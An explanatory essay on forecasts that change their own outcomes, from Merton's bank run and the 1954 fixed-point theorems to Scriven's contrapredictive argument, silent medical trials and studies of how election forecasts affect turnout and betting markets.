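# Forecasting Markets, People and Software That Respond to Forecasts

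## What changes when a system can respond to its forecast?

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, often with a probability attached. Most forecasting methods assume that making the forecast does not affect the event. This is true for weather, since announcing a 70% chance of rain makes rain neither more nor less likely. But a traffic forecast can change the traffic. If a navigation service reports that the northern road will be clear at eight o'clock, drivers who see the report may take that road and jam it. The forecast might have been correct if the service had not published it.

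Roads, stock markets, elections, hospital wards and some computer programs are reactive systems, meaning that their behaviour changes because someone forecasts it or acts on the forecast. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) borrows the historian Yuval Noah Harari's distinction between level-one systems, such as the weather, which predictions do not affect, and level-two systems, such as the oil price, which they do. News that a model forecasts a $20 rise in the oil price next week can prompt traders to buy today, which can push the price well past the forecast.

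### Basic terms

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private forecasts from public ones. A public forecast can reach people able to affect the outcome, as a radio traffic bulletin does. A private forecast cannot reach them, as when an analyst writes down an election prediction and locks it in a drawer until the polls close. Even a forecast seen by one person can be public in this sense. A risk score on a single doctor's screen is public because that doctor can change what happens to the patient.

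The response function R gives the outcome, R(p), when a forecaster publishes p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use this notation to restate Grunberg and Modigliani's question of whether any forecast satisfies R(p) = p. Such a forecast is self-consistent, meaning it is still correct after publication.

In a made-up case, a service forecasts the share p of drivers who will use the northern road. Drivers avoid a road they expect to be busy, and the share who actually use it is R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. Publishing 20% brings 68% of drivers onto the road, and publishing a corrected forecast of 68% brings only 39%. A forecast of 50% brings exactly 50%. Repeated correction converges on that figure (the next rounds give 56%, 46% and 52%). *Volatile Decision Dynamics*, a paper on route-choice experiments, describes researchers who hope to do the same for real roads. They would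 measure how drivers react to advice, compute the resulting traffic, revise the advice and repeat. This works only if they know how drivers react and the revisions converge.

The feedback in this example is negative, because a higher forecast lowers the outcome. A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it makes the forecast outcome less likely, like the report of a clear road. It is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the outcome more likely. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example, a video platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a clip, so the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Either kind of forecast can be accurate or inaccurate. Harari's oil forecast moves the price in the predicted direction but is still wrong, while the 50% traffic forecast is exactly right even though the feedback is negative.

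A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which an outcome occurred, and forecasters use it as the starting probability for a new case. If it rained on 9 of the last 30 New Year's Days, a forecaster would start at 30% for the next one. She has good calibration if events happen as often as her probabilities imply, so that it rains on about 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain. Reactions to forecasts can make both measures misleading, because the past cases may date from before anyone was forecasting, and a poor calibration record may mean only that people heeded the warnings.

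### Merton's bank

The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) tells a parable about the Last National Bank, which in 1932 is sound and has plenty of ready assets. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms others, and the bank fails within two days. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at the start but causes the behaviour that makes it true. He calls the result a "reign of error", because the prophet can point to the collapse as proof of having been right all along.

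Merton used the bank example to illustrate an argument that was mainly about racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes. Merton argued that the exclusion led to the strikebreaking. Shut out of the unions and of most other jobs, many Black workers had little choice but to take the work that strikes left open, which seemed to confirm the charge. As evidence, Merton noted that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had let Black workers in.

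A bank can also fail because it was insolvent, and from outside the two failures look alike. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, therefore proposes a counterfactual test: would the outcome have been different if people had believed otherwise? Biggs also requires that at least some of those involved mistake the cause. Driving on the left in Britain doesn't meet this second condition, since every driver knows that the custom holds only because others keep to it. A forecaster doesn't need the second condition, because an outcome that depends on the forecast is a problem whether or not anyone is confused about why.

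Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. Twenty years later, Merton's essay gave the subject its best-known phrase, "self-fulfilling prophecy", and covered the self-defeating case, the "suicidal prophecy", in a footnote. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a self-consistent forecast can exist even when people react to it. Economists took up the idea, but machine learning developed on the assumption that a model's predictions do not affect its data. The field returned to the question only in 2020, when Juan Perdomo and colleagues founded the study of performative prediction. Social theorists call a forecast's influence on its own target reflexivity, while machine-learning researchers call it performativity.

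### Three routes

A forecast can become inaccurate through reaction, intervention or parallel discovery. Reaction occurs when the agents whose behaviour was forecast learn of the forecast and behave differently. Intervention occurs when someone else with power over the outcome reads the forecast and acts to change the outcome. Parallel discovery occurs when agents in the system find the same regularity as the forecaster and act on it, even if nobody publishes anything.

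Drivers, like Merton's depositors, react to the information they receive. If every driver receives the same news of a jam, more of them may switch to the alternative road than are needed to even out the traffic. *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (2010) explains this problem and suggests sending drivers different advice, asking some to stay on their road and others to leave it.

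Drivers' reactions also depend on whether the drivers are people or AI agents. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of a small GPT model repeatedly choose between two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of drivers on the same road, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. When a daily bulletin named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the agents spread out fairly evenly and averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a one-sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch, so the recommended road might fill up. The warning put off nearly all the agents, so the rush it predicted never happened. About 96% took the other road, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any agent on the crowded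 road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but hardly any did.

Groups of 20 people who read the same tip and the same warning averaged 62 minutes. Some of them habitually followed the tip and others habitually avoided it. This mix may have kept the roads balanced, though the experiment did not isolate the cause. The response function therefore depends on the population and the message, and a forecaster who has measured it for one cannot assume it holds for another. Results also varied between models. Claude and Gemini models also moved away from the recommended road but never locked onto the other one, while a newer GPT model at its default settings locked onto one road even without a warning. These agents are a counterexample to Merton's view that predictions influence events only in human affairs.

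A forecast can prompt an intervention that changes the outcome even if the people it describes don't know about it. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. A doctor who sees a high risk can give fluids and hydrocortisone and prevent the fall. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a 60% risk, and treatment protects half of the 60 who would otherwise deteriorate. Only 30 deteriorate, so the model appears to exaggerate the risk in a routine calibration check, and more effective treatment would make this apparent error larger.

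A forecast can make the outcome it predicts more or less likely, depending on how the decision-maker uses it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* contrasts two ways clinicians use forecasts. They give cholesterol drugs to people at high risk of a heart attack, which makes the heart attack less likely. But when a treatment is scarce, as ventilators were in the pandemic, they may reserve it for patients with good prospects. A poor forecast then helps cause a patient's death, and the death counts as a correct prediction.

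### What secrecy can and cannot do

In both reaction and intervention, the forecast changes the outcome because somebody reads it and acts differently. Keeping the forecast from that reader prevents the change. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn argued in *Statistics as Applied to Human Action* that the trouble comes from announcing a prediction rather than from knowing the outcome in advance. Publishing the Nautical Almanack, a table of the positions of heavenly bodies, does not affect the planets, but publishing a prediction of human conduct almost certainly has some effect on that conduct unless its subjects never see the prediction or cannot understand it. Venn gives the example of the prophet Jonah, who announced that Nineveh would be destroyed. The people repented, and God spared the city. If Jonah had foretold the repentance instead, the people might never have repented.

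Hospitals now use secrecy in this way when they test a model. In a silent trial, the model makes predictions about real patients as they arrive, and researchers withhold them from the clinicians. Radiology departments call this shadow mode. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports one such trial from Britain's National Health Service, in which radiologists could not see the software's findings and reviewers studied them afterwards. A silent trial measures accuracy fairly, but it doesn't help patients while it lasts.

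Secrecy does not prevent parallel discovery, because other people can reach the same forecast from the same evidence. A trader who notices that a share tends to rise at the end of the month can tell nobody, and other traders will still have the same price records. Ezaki and colleagues showed this effect in a version of their game with no bulletin, where each agent saw only its own recent trips. In one run the agents began with 21 on one road and 29 on the other, and the next round reversed those numbers. Then all 29 on the slower road switched while 19 of the other 21 stayed put, leaving a split of 2 to 48. From there almost the whole population changed roads every morning, because each agent had drawn the same lesson from its own trips and acting on it together made it false. Across the ten runs the average trip took 96 minutes, compared with 64 when the researchers published the tip.

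That result depends a good deal on the agents being similar. Simulated drivers with the same kind of private experience stayed close to an even split when they were only more likely, not certain, to choose the faster road. The agents who kept swapping roads expected yesterday's quicker road to be quicker today and were wrong nearly every day, but an outsider who privately forecast another swap would nearly always have been right.

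### Drift and chaos

Forecasts also go wrong through ordinary drift, in which the world changes for reasons unrelated to the forecast. For example, patients get older, treatments improve and clinics change how they record data. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists these changes separately from the effects of using the model. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) sorts such changes by their origin, such as an outside influence or the process that generates the outcome.

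*The silent trial* describes a model whose performance fell even though no one could have reacted to its predictions. The model predicted which infants had an obstructed kidney, and neither clinicians nor patients could respond because the predictions were hidden from clinicians. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all shifted. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91.

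When a forecast is public, drift is hard to distinguish from a reaction to the forecast, because either can make a model that used to work fail. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, note that standard drift detectors show that something changed but not why. They propose an experiment that replaces the model's predictions for some incoming cases with labels from a fixed pattern, then swaps the labels after a set period. If a type of case becomes more common whenever it receives a certain label, and the effect moves with the label after the swap, the predictions are driving the change. The method worked well on simulated data when the influence was strong or the periods were long. But in some settings the false alarm rate reached 20%, well above the 1% that the significance threshold implies. The test also requires giving some cases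 arbitrary predictions, which few hospitals could accept.

Chaos is a different obstacle to forecasting, in which small errors in measuring the present grow until the forecast is useless. Beinhocker (2013), in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*, illustrates this with the logistic map, a rule that computes each value from the previous one, T, as cT − cT². With c = 4, a starting value of 0.200 leads to 0.96 after nine steps, while 0.201 leads to 0.45. The rule does not depend on what anyone predicts, so a more exact starting value allows a longer forecast. Beinhocker also distinguishes reflexive systems from simple feedback. A thermostat responds to the temperature by a fixed rule that an engineer can look up, whereas the agents in a reflexive system revise their rules as they learn, so a forecaster has to predict the revisions too.

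Under drift or chaos, the response function R is flat, because the outcome is the same whatever the forecaster publishes. Drift changes the height of the line from year to year, and chaos makes the height hard to compute. Reaction and intervention give the line a slope. Parallel discovery can leave it flat, because the agents act on what they have learned whether or not a forecast appears. An experiment that varies the published predictions, like the one Gower-Winter and colleagues propose, can therefore miss parallel discovery entirely.

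## Can a published forecast of human behaviour come true?

Morgenstern thought a published forecast of human behaviour could not come true. His 1928 book *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting") grew out of a stay at Harvard, where the Harvard Economic Service was trying to read the business cycle from regular patterns in a few curves. Morgenstern doubted that an economy was simple enough for this. He also objected that the economy reacts to the forecast, a problem better data would not remove. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, he thought this reaction distinguished forecasts of social events from forecasts of natural ones.

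*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) takes a standard example from the philosopher Roger Buck. An economist forecasts a wheat glut and a low price. Farmers who believe the forecast plant something else, so there is no glut and the price stays up. If the economist allows for this and forecasts a high price instead, farmers plant more wheat and the price falls. Every correction seems to set off a reaction that calls for another correction. Morgenstern illustrated this regress with Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will try to catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work this out and wait at the earlier station, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on forever.

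Holmes wants to be wherever Moriarty doesn't expect him, so he will act against any forecast of his destination that he hears. But the farmers want a good return on their land and don't care whether the economist is right. If a forecast price leads them to plant just enough wheat to produce that price, they have no reason to plant a different amount.

### The 1954 theorem

Grunberg and Modigliani asked whether a published forecast could come true in markets, and Simon asked the same about elections. Simon considered the bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards the candidate leading in a poll, and the underdog effect, in which they move towards the one behind. Both 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but for a forecast of a single number the intermediate value theorem from basic calculus is enough.

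Suppose the forecast p and the outcome R(p) are both shares between 0 and 1, and R is continuous, so a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Let g(p) = R(p) − p, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast. Then g(0) = R(0), which cannot be negative, and g(1) = R(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. Because g is continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. For that p, R(p) = p, so the forecast is self-consistent.

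Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the same proof as a drawing exercise. A square has a diagonal from its bottom left corner to its top right, a point on its left edge for R(0) and a point on its right edge for R(1). Any unbroken line that joins the two points without leaving the square must touch the diagonal, and the point where it touches represents a forecast that comes true.

The outcome must also have limits. A percentage share always lies between 0 and 100, but a price might have no limits. If every forecast made the price settle a dollar above it, so that R(p) = p + 1, no forecast would be right. Grunberg and Modigliani therefore assumed that the price has a floor and a ceiling. They also extended the result to forecasts of several variables at once.

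In the theorem, the forecaster solves R(p) = p before publishing anything, so it does not matter whether a series of corrections would converge. If R(p) = 1 − p, for instance, publishing 60% yields 40% and publishing 40% yields 60%, so the corrections alternate forever. Yet 50% is self-consistent, and a forecaster who knows R can publish it the first time. Buck misread the theorem in 1963 as answering Morgenstern on his own terms, with the forecaster correcting repeatedly until the corrections die away. *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) called this mistake "admittedly tempting".

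### One forecast, three, or none

A candidate might attract sympathy votes when people think she is losing, so that if voters expect her to get a share p, she gets R(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p. Before any poll they expect 25%, so she is heading for 60%. A pollster who works this out and tells nobody will be right. If the pollster publishes 60%, she loses much of the sympathy vote and gets 46%. Solving p = 0.7 − 0.4p gives 50%, which is the only self-consistent forecast because R falls steadily as p rises. If the pollster publishes 50%, she gets 50%, ten points less than if the pollster had published nothing.

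In a bank run the feedback is positive. Let p be the forecast share of depositors who will withdraw their money, and suppose the share who withdraw after seeing the forecast is R(p) = 3p² − 2p³. This curve is S-shaped, so small forecasts alarm hardly anyone, large ones alarm nearly everyone, and the response is steepest in the middle. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% all come true if published. Even a forecaster who knows R perfectly therefore can't tell from R alone what will happen, because the outcome depends on which forecast is published. The 50% forecast is unstable. If the forecaster starts slightly above or below it and keeps replacing the forecast with the resulting share of withdrawals, the forecasts move further from 50%. Publishing 40% yields 35%, and publishing 35% yields 28%, while publishing 60% yields 65% and then 72%.

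With positive feedback, it is easier to get a direction right than an exact figure. Patomäki's *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy* reproduces a classification by the sociologist Richard Henshel. In it, self-fulfilling reactions make forecasts of direction or rank more accurate but have an uncertain effect on forecasts of a number. For example, if workers and firms believe a forecast of higher inflation, workers may demand higher wages and firms may raise prices, and inflation can overshoot the published figure. In the same classification, self-defeating reactions make both kinds of forecast less accurate. That holds for a forecaster who ignores the reaction, but one who allows for it can be exact, as the 50% election forecast shows.

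In the last case, everyone in a town goes to the beach if the forecast crowd is less than half the town, and otherwise everyone stays at home. R(p) is therefore 1 when p is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. No forecast is self-consistent, because R drops from above the diagonal to below it without touching it. However, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster who randomises can achieve calibration even when R jumps.

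### Whole votes and sudden jumps

Real elections break the continuity condition because votes come in whole numbers. The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert raised this objection in 1982. Harel illustrates it with a town of ten voters, where a candidate's share can take only eleven values (0%, 10%, 20% and so on), so R cannot be a continuous curve. The cosmologist John Barrow made the same objection in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". Simon replied to Aubert in print and returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

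Aubert and Barrow are right about the proof, but the resulting forecast error is small in practice. If the sympathy candidate runs in an electorate of eleven and her result is rounded to whole votes, a forecast of 5 votes gets her 6, and a forecast of 6 gets her 5. No forecast is exactly right, but the best ones miss by a single vote. This holds for an electorate of any size, provided that moving the forecast by one vote never moves the result by more than one. The result cannot be below the lowest possible forecast or above the highest. So if no forecast is exact, there must be two neighbouring forecasts where the result switches from above the forecast to below it, and each of those misses by only one vote. In a city of a million voters, rounding would hide an error that small. It matters only when one vote decides the race, as it does here, where the candidate wins if the pollster announces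 that she will lose 5 to 6 and loses if the pollster announces that she will win.

Øfsti and Østerberg objected that people read a forecast of 42.8752% as 43%, so R also moves in steps. The same reasoning applies, with percentage points in place of votes.

A larger jump is harder to dismiss. *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem* (Henshel, 1995) gives the example of a shop that charges $39.99 instead of $40. If retailers are right to do this, many shoppers who would pay $39.99 refuse to pay $40, so sales drop suddenly at $40. Unlike the gap between one vote and the next, this drop does not shrink as the number of shoppers grows. Henshel suggested that the 1954 theorem might be logically sound but apply to no actual cases.

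A jump in R does not always remove the self-consistent forecast, though a sudden drop, like the one at the beach, can. The graph of R starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, and an upward jump cannot carry it down across the line. If higher forecasts never lower the outcome, a self-consistent forecast exists however abruptly R rises, by a result that the logician Alfred Tarski published in 1955. A bank run therefore always has one, even if depositors panic all at once.

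A crowd is more likely to produce such a drop when its members are alike. One person may switch abruptly at a certain forecast, but if a thousand people switch at a thousand different forecasts, the total changes gradually. The near-identical AI drivers in Ezaki and colleagues' experiments moved together, and so would shoppers who all treat $40 as the limit. Harel concludes that once continuity fails, someone has to check case by case whether a correct public forecast exists. This seems right, and for large and varied populations one often will.

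### Finding the right forecast

The theorem proves that a self-consistent forecast exists but does not show how to find it. To find it, the forecaster must know R. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's market this means knowing every equation that governs the market, including the one for how far suppliers will believe the forecast.

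In the sympathy candidate example, the correct forecast depends on how many voters believe the pollster. Suppose the candidate and the voters' sympathies stay the same, but only half the voters believe the pollster and the other half go on expecting 25%. The average expectation is then halfway between p and 25%, and the response becomes R(p) = 0.65 − 0.2p. A pollster who assumes that everyone will believe the poll publishes 50%, and the candidate gets 55%. The correct forecast would have been about 54.2%.

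Errors of this kind can persist. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 extension by Rothschild, set in a farm market where this year's planting determines next year's supply. If the market is stable to begin with and the public forecast is exactly right, the price swings less each year until it settles. If the forecast is wrong and farmers believe it even partly, the price never settles.

Palacio-Vera's own model gives more reason for hope, because people in it revise their expectations after each mistake. Some are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam. Others are "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, the group settles at a level that does not depend on the forecast. A correct public forecast is then possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not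 know how many people believe it. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when no correct private one is, because the announcement coordinates the group, though the forecaster must first get people to believe it. These results are theoretical, and the one for hermits requires the group to settle. The AI drivers who swapped roads every morning never settled, even though they were also avoiding traffic.

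Uncertainty adds another difficulty. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that when traders in an exchange economy face uncertainty, even a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. This holds even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

Economists nevertheless built a great deal on the 1954 proofs. Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2026) stress in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* that the proofs showed only that reactions might not spoil a forecast. In 1961 John Muth drew on the proofs for his theory of rational expectations, which assumes that people's expectations already agree with the predictions of the relevant economic theory. Under that assumption the reaction to a forecast is no longer a problem, but a real forecaster cannot use it to work out R. Modigliani and Simon were themselves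 critical of rational expectations.

### People who want the forecast to fail

Grunberg and Modigliani acknowledged that their theorem does not cover people who set out to falsify the forecast. Forecasting then becomes a game of matching coins in which the forecaster has to show a coin first. They thought this case had little practical importance.

Harel disagrees and sorts self-defeating reactions into three kinds. A weak reaction is predictable and isn't meant to falsify the forecast, like the farmers' response to a wheat forecast. A strong reaction is unpredictable because it involves invention. A vicious reaction is one that people intend to make the forecast false.

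As an example of a strong reaction, Harel imagines a physicist who forecasts that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days, correctly judging that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the forecast and invents something that can. Harel concludes that strong reactions always make a correct public forecast impossible, but this conflates two problems. The first is that the forecaster cannot know R if the invention is unforeseeable. R may still have a self-consistent value, though, which the forecaster could guess by luck, and Harel grants that inventions can upset private forecasts too. The second problem, which Jonah also faced in Nineveh, would remain even if the physicist had foreseen the invention. Announcing an impact gets the device built, and if announcing a miss means that nobody builds it, either announcement would be false.

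The vicious case needs people who gain from discrediting the forecaster. Harel's example is a ministry economist who sets the price of wheat by forecasting supply and demand. Growers who want a higher price produce less than the forecast. They lose money that year, but the shortage discredits the economist and may persuade the minister to raise the price. Harel suggests that companies under price caps do this in practice, and mentions the food shortages that followed caps in Hungary. Those shortages are weak evidence, since a cap that makes production less profitable can cause them without any scheme. Harel accepts that other explanations are possible and that companies would hide such a scheme.

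### Does a contrary agent refute prediction itself?

Philosophers have disagreed about what it would prove if an agent were determined to do the opposite of what was forecast. Adolf Grünbaum denied that the problem is unique to people, and in 1956 gave the example of a homing missile. A computer predicts that the missile will miss, the prediction reaches the missile as new instructions, and the missile changes course and hits. Buck answered in 1963 that the missile follows instructions, whereas farmers act on beliefs. Grünbaum replied that he had been criticizing Merton's account, which used a different definition from Buck's, and Buck concluded that they were talking past each other. Harel agrees with Buck that the agents must have beliefs, but allows that robots or advanced AI systems could qualify. For a forecaster, the missile and the farmers pose the same problem, because in both cases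 the outcome depends on the forecast.

The philosopher Jenann Ismael has used an even simpler machine, a "counterpredictive device" built to act contrary to any prediction of its behaviour that it is given. A lamp could do this if its circuit switched it on when the input was "off" and off when the input was "on". The lamp is deterministic, so an observer who sees the wiring and the input can privately forecast exactly what it will do. But a public forecast, one that is fed into the lamp, will always be wrong.

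Michael Scriven thought a clever enough person could defeat private forecasts as well. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) describes a "contrapredictive", someone who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option they choose. Such a person could toss a coin, but with two options the predictor would still be right half the time. A better strategy is to work out the prediction and do something else. Suppose the contrapredictive has all the predictor's information and can calculate whatever follows from it before the deadline. If the information implied that they would choose option A, they would work this out and choose B. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none at all. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because the contrapredictive can work it out without being told. Scriven concludes that such a prediction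 can't be made, even in secret.

The predictor cannot succeed by working out the prediction and then reversing it, because the contrapredictive can reproduce the reversal too and act against whatever prediction comes last. If there are only two options, a third person who knows the predictor's answer can name the choice exactly. With a hundred options, this observer learns only that the choice will not be the one predicted, and the contrapredictive may be trying to evade the observer as well. Scriven thought that such choices still have causes, which an investigator could identify afterwards. His argument is therefore compatible with determinism if that means every choice has an explanation, but not if it means every choice is predictable in principle.

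A year later, Lewis and Richardson found a gap in the proof, which they described in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. The proof assumes that the predictor and the person avoiding prediction can both finish their calculations. But the predictor has to work through the avoider's reasoning, which includes the avoider's attempt to work through the predictor's. If each needs one more hour of computing than the other uses, they cannot both finish. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider never learns the prediction and the predictor can be right. If only the avoider finishes, the predictor has to guess.

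Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor there could be an avoider who escapes, but also hold that for any avoider there could be a predictor who succeeds. Scriven needed a single avoider whom no possible predictor could catch. An avoider with no limit on calculation would meet this need, but Lewis and Richardson show that, unless the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations, such an avoider would have to be able to calculate endlessly. They deny that this is possible even in principle. Their objection leaves Scriven's argument with a narrower use, as a warning that a private forecast of an opponent is safe only while the opponent cannot reproduce it in time to act.

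## How much do forecasts change elections, epidemics, schooling and medical care?

The 1954 proofs hold for any continuous response function, steep or nearly flat, so they don't show how strongly real people react. That has to be measured, which is difficult because forecasts and outcomes usually share causes. For instance, turnout tends to be lower in lopsided elections. Some voters may stay home because a forecast convinced them the race was over, but campaigns also put less effort into such races, which could lower turnout even without a forecast.

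To isolate a forecast's effect, researchers need forecasts that differ for reasons unrelated to the outcome. They can assign forecasts at random or use an arbitrary cut-off. For example, if an agency labels everyone who scores below 60 as high-risk, people who score 59 and 61 are nearly alike but get different labels.

A forecaster's mistake can occasionally also show whether people respond to the forecast itself. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) describes one from election night in 2018, when the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House. Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds jumped by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. The forecast may not have caused these moves, since traders could see the same partial counts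 and may have misread them too.

### Win probabilities and turnout

Election forecasts can give a candidate's expected vote share or her chance of winning. For the same lead, the chance of winning is usually much further from 50%. Westwood and colleagues tested how the choice of number affects people by having 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel read about a made-up Senate race in which one candidate shared their views. Some saw that candidate's expected vote share, some her chance of winning and some both, all based on the same imaginary polls.

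For the candidate, a 55% vote share corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw the 55% figure expected her to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw the 87% figure expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. Nearly 9% of those who saw only a chance of winning gave a vote share within one percentage point of it, so they had probably confused the chance of winning with the vote share.

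A second experiment tested whether such impressions affect behaviour. In it, 1,171 people started with $15 each and played five rounds of a game. In each round, every player joined a random team and could pay $1 to vote, which supposedly raised the team's chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a projected vote share and a probability of winning. Both supposedly came from a poll of the players, but the researchers had generated them at random.

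Players voted less as the probability moved away from 50%. A gap of 20 points lowered voting by about 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.8 to 5.1. A gap of 40 points lowered it by 6.9. The projected vote share had no detectable effect, though this was a weaker test because the share varied only between 40% and 60%.

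A player who cared only about money would have voted only if the chance of casting the deciding vote was above 25%, since winning instead of losing was worth $4. The chance is almost never that high unless the race is extremely close, and it becomes even less likely to be that high as the group grows. But in a follow-up with 238 people, players reacted about equally whether the group had roughly 32 members or 512. Another follow-up with groups of 4 to 21 found an effect about twice as large as the original, and group size again made no difference. The players seem to have judged only whether the race looked open. The original team ran all of these replications.

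Lower turnout changes who wins only if it affects one side more than the other. Suppose 60% of each candidate's supporters normally vote and the leader is ahead by 51 votes to 49. If turnout falls by 3.4 points on both sides, she still wins. If it falls only among her supporters, her 51 votes become 48 and she loses. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no sign that players on the leading team reacted differently from those on the trailing one. They suggest that forecasts may still have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016, because the websites that published win probabilities had a left-leaning audience and Democrats were unusually confident of an easy victory. Clinton lost Michigan by only 0.2 points, so even a slightly larger drop in turnout among her supporters could have mattered there, but a game played for money can't show that this happened.

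### Real voters

Field experiments give weaker and less consistent results. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) gave voters polls that showed either a close race or a comfortable lead. The polls changed voters' beliefs about the race but not their turnout. A much larger trial during the 2014 elections for governor also found little relationship between the polls people received and whether they voted. The researchers caution that their evidence depends on assumptions about how much the polls changed people's beliefs.

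Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, reached the opposite conclusion. They object that some earlier experiments compared a message about a close race with a message about something else, so the wording might have caused any difference in turnout. How the message is delivered may matter too. Westwood and colleagues cite studies in which telling people by telephone about polls showing a tighter race raised turnout, but sending postcards had no effect, perhaps because recipients didn't read them.

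The largest estimate Westwood and colleagues cite comes from France's overseas territories, where a voting reform created a natural experiment. Turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls were released. Exit polls nearly reveal the result, so this figure is better treated as a rough upper limit on the effect of ordinary forecasts, which leave more doubt.

Forecasts may also change which candidate people choose, through the bandwagon and underdog effects that interested Simon. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls*, a survey experiment, found that people were more likely to vote for a party after learning that it was gaining in the polls, and found no underdog effect. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Unkelbach, John and Vogel, 2022), a study of the 2021 German election, describes the evidence for a bandwagon effect as mixed.

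One reason for the mixed evidence may be that people react to forecasts in opposite directions. For *Swaying the Public*, Yang, Cai and colleagues built a website with real forecasts of the races for governor in the 2022 US midterms and recruited 1,327 people in 15 states. In written answers before the election, 29% said that they would vote regardless or that other factors would decide whether they voted. About 9% said that seeing their candidate ahead might discourage voting, and 7% said it might encourage it. For a candidate who was behind, 6% said it might discourage voting and 9% said it might encourage it. If people behave as they described, many could react to a forecast while total turnout hardly changes.

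The design of the chart also mattered. When the forecast favoured a Republican, people who saw it as a pair of shaded bars rated their intention to vote 0.78 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than people who saw a single cluster of dots. The study had no comparison group that stated its voting intentions without seeing a forecast. Its participants were also unusually keen voters, with about 77% reporting that they voted, compared with national turnout of 46%.

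Even a small shift in votes can change the result of a close election. According to The Loop's *How powerful are polls in influencing election outcomes*, margins below 2.5 percentage points have decided more than a quarter of parliamentary elections in the European Union since 2000.

### Betting odds as public signals

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, produce a win probability that changes by the minute. In 2025 the market company Kalshi agreed to supply its odds to CNN and CNBC (*The perils of election prediction markets*, Good Authority, 2025). *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) argues that such prices can influence what people do as well as summarise opinion. Many donors may privately suspect that a candidate can no longer win but hesitate to act alone. A low public price shows them that others think so too.

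According to Nechepurenko, a price is most likely to influence events when it is public and easy to understand, the change lasts, and people treat the market as credible. People must also be trying to coordinate under uncertainty, as donors are when they decide whether to abandon a candidate. Nechepurenko expects donors, party officials and journalists to respond much more than ordinary voters.

Nechepurenko predicts which price changes will have influence by multiplying three quantities. The first, persistence, compares price swings over half an hour with swings over five minutes. It is above 1 if a move tends to continue and below 1 if it tends to reverse. The second is higher when trading is mostly in one direction, and the third is higher when trading is spread across many traders instead of dominated by a few.

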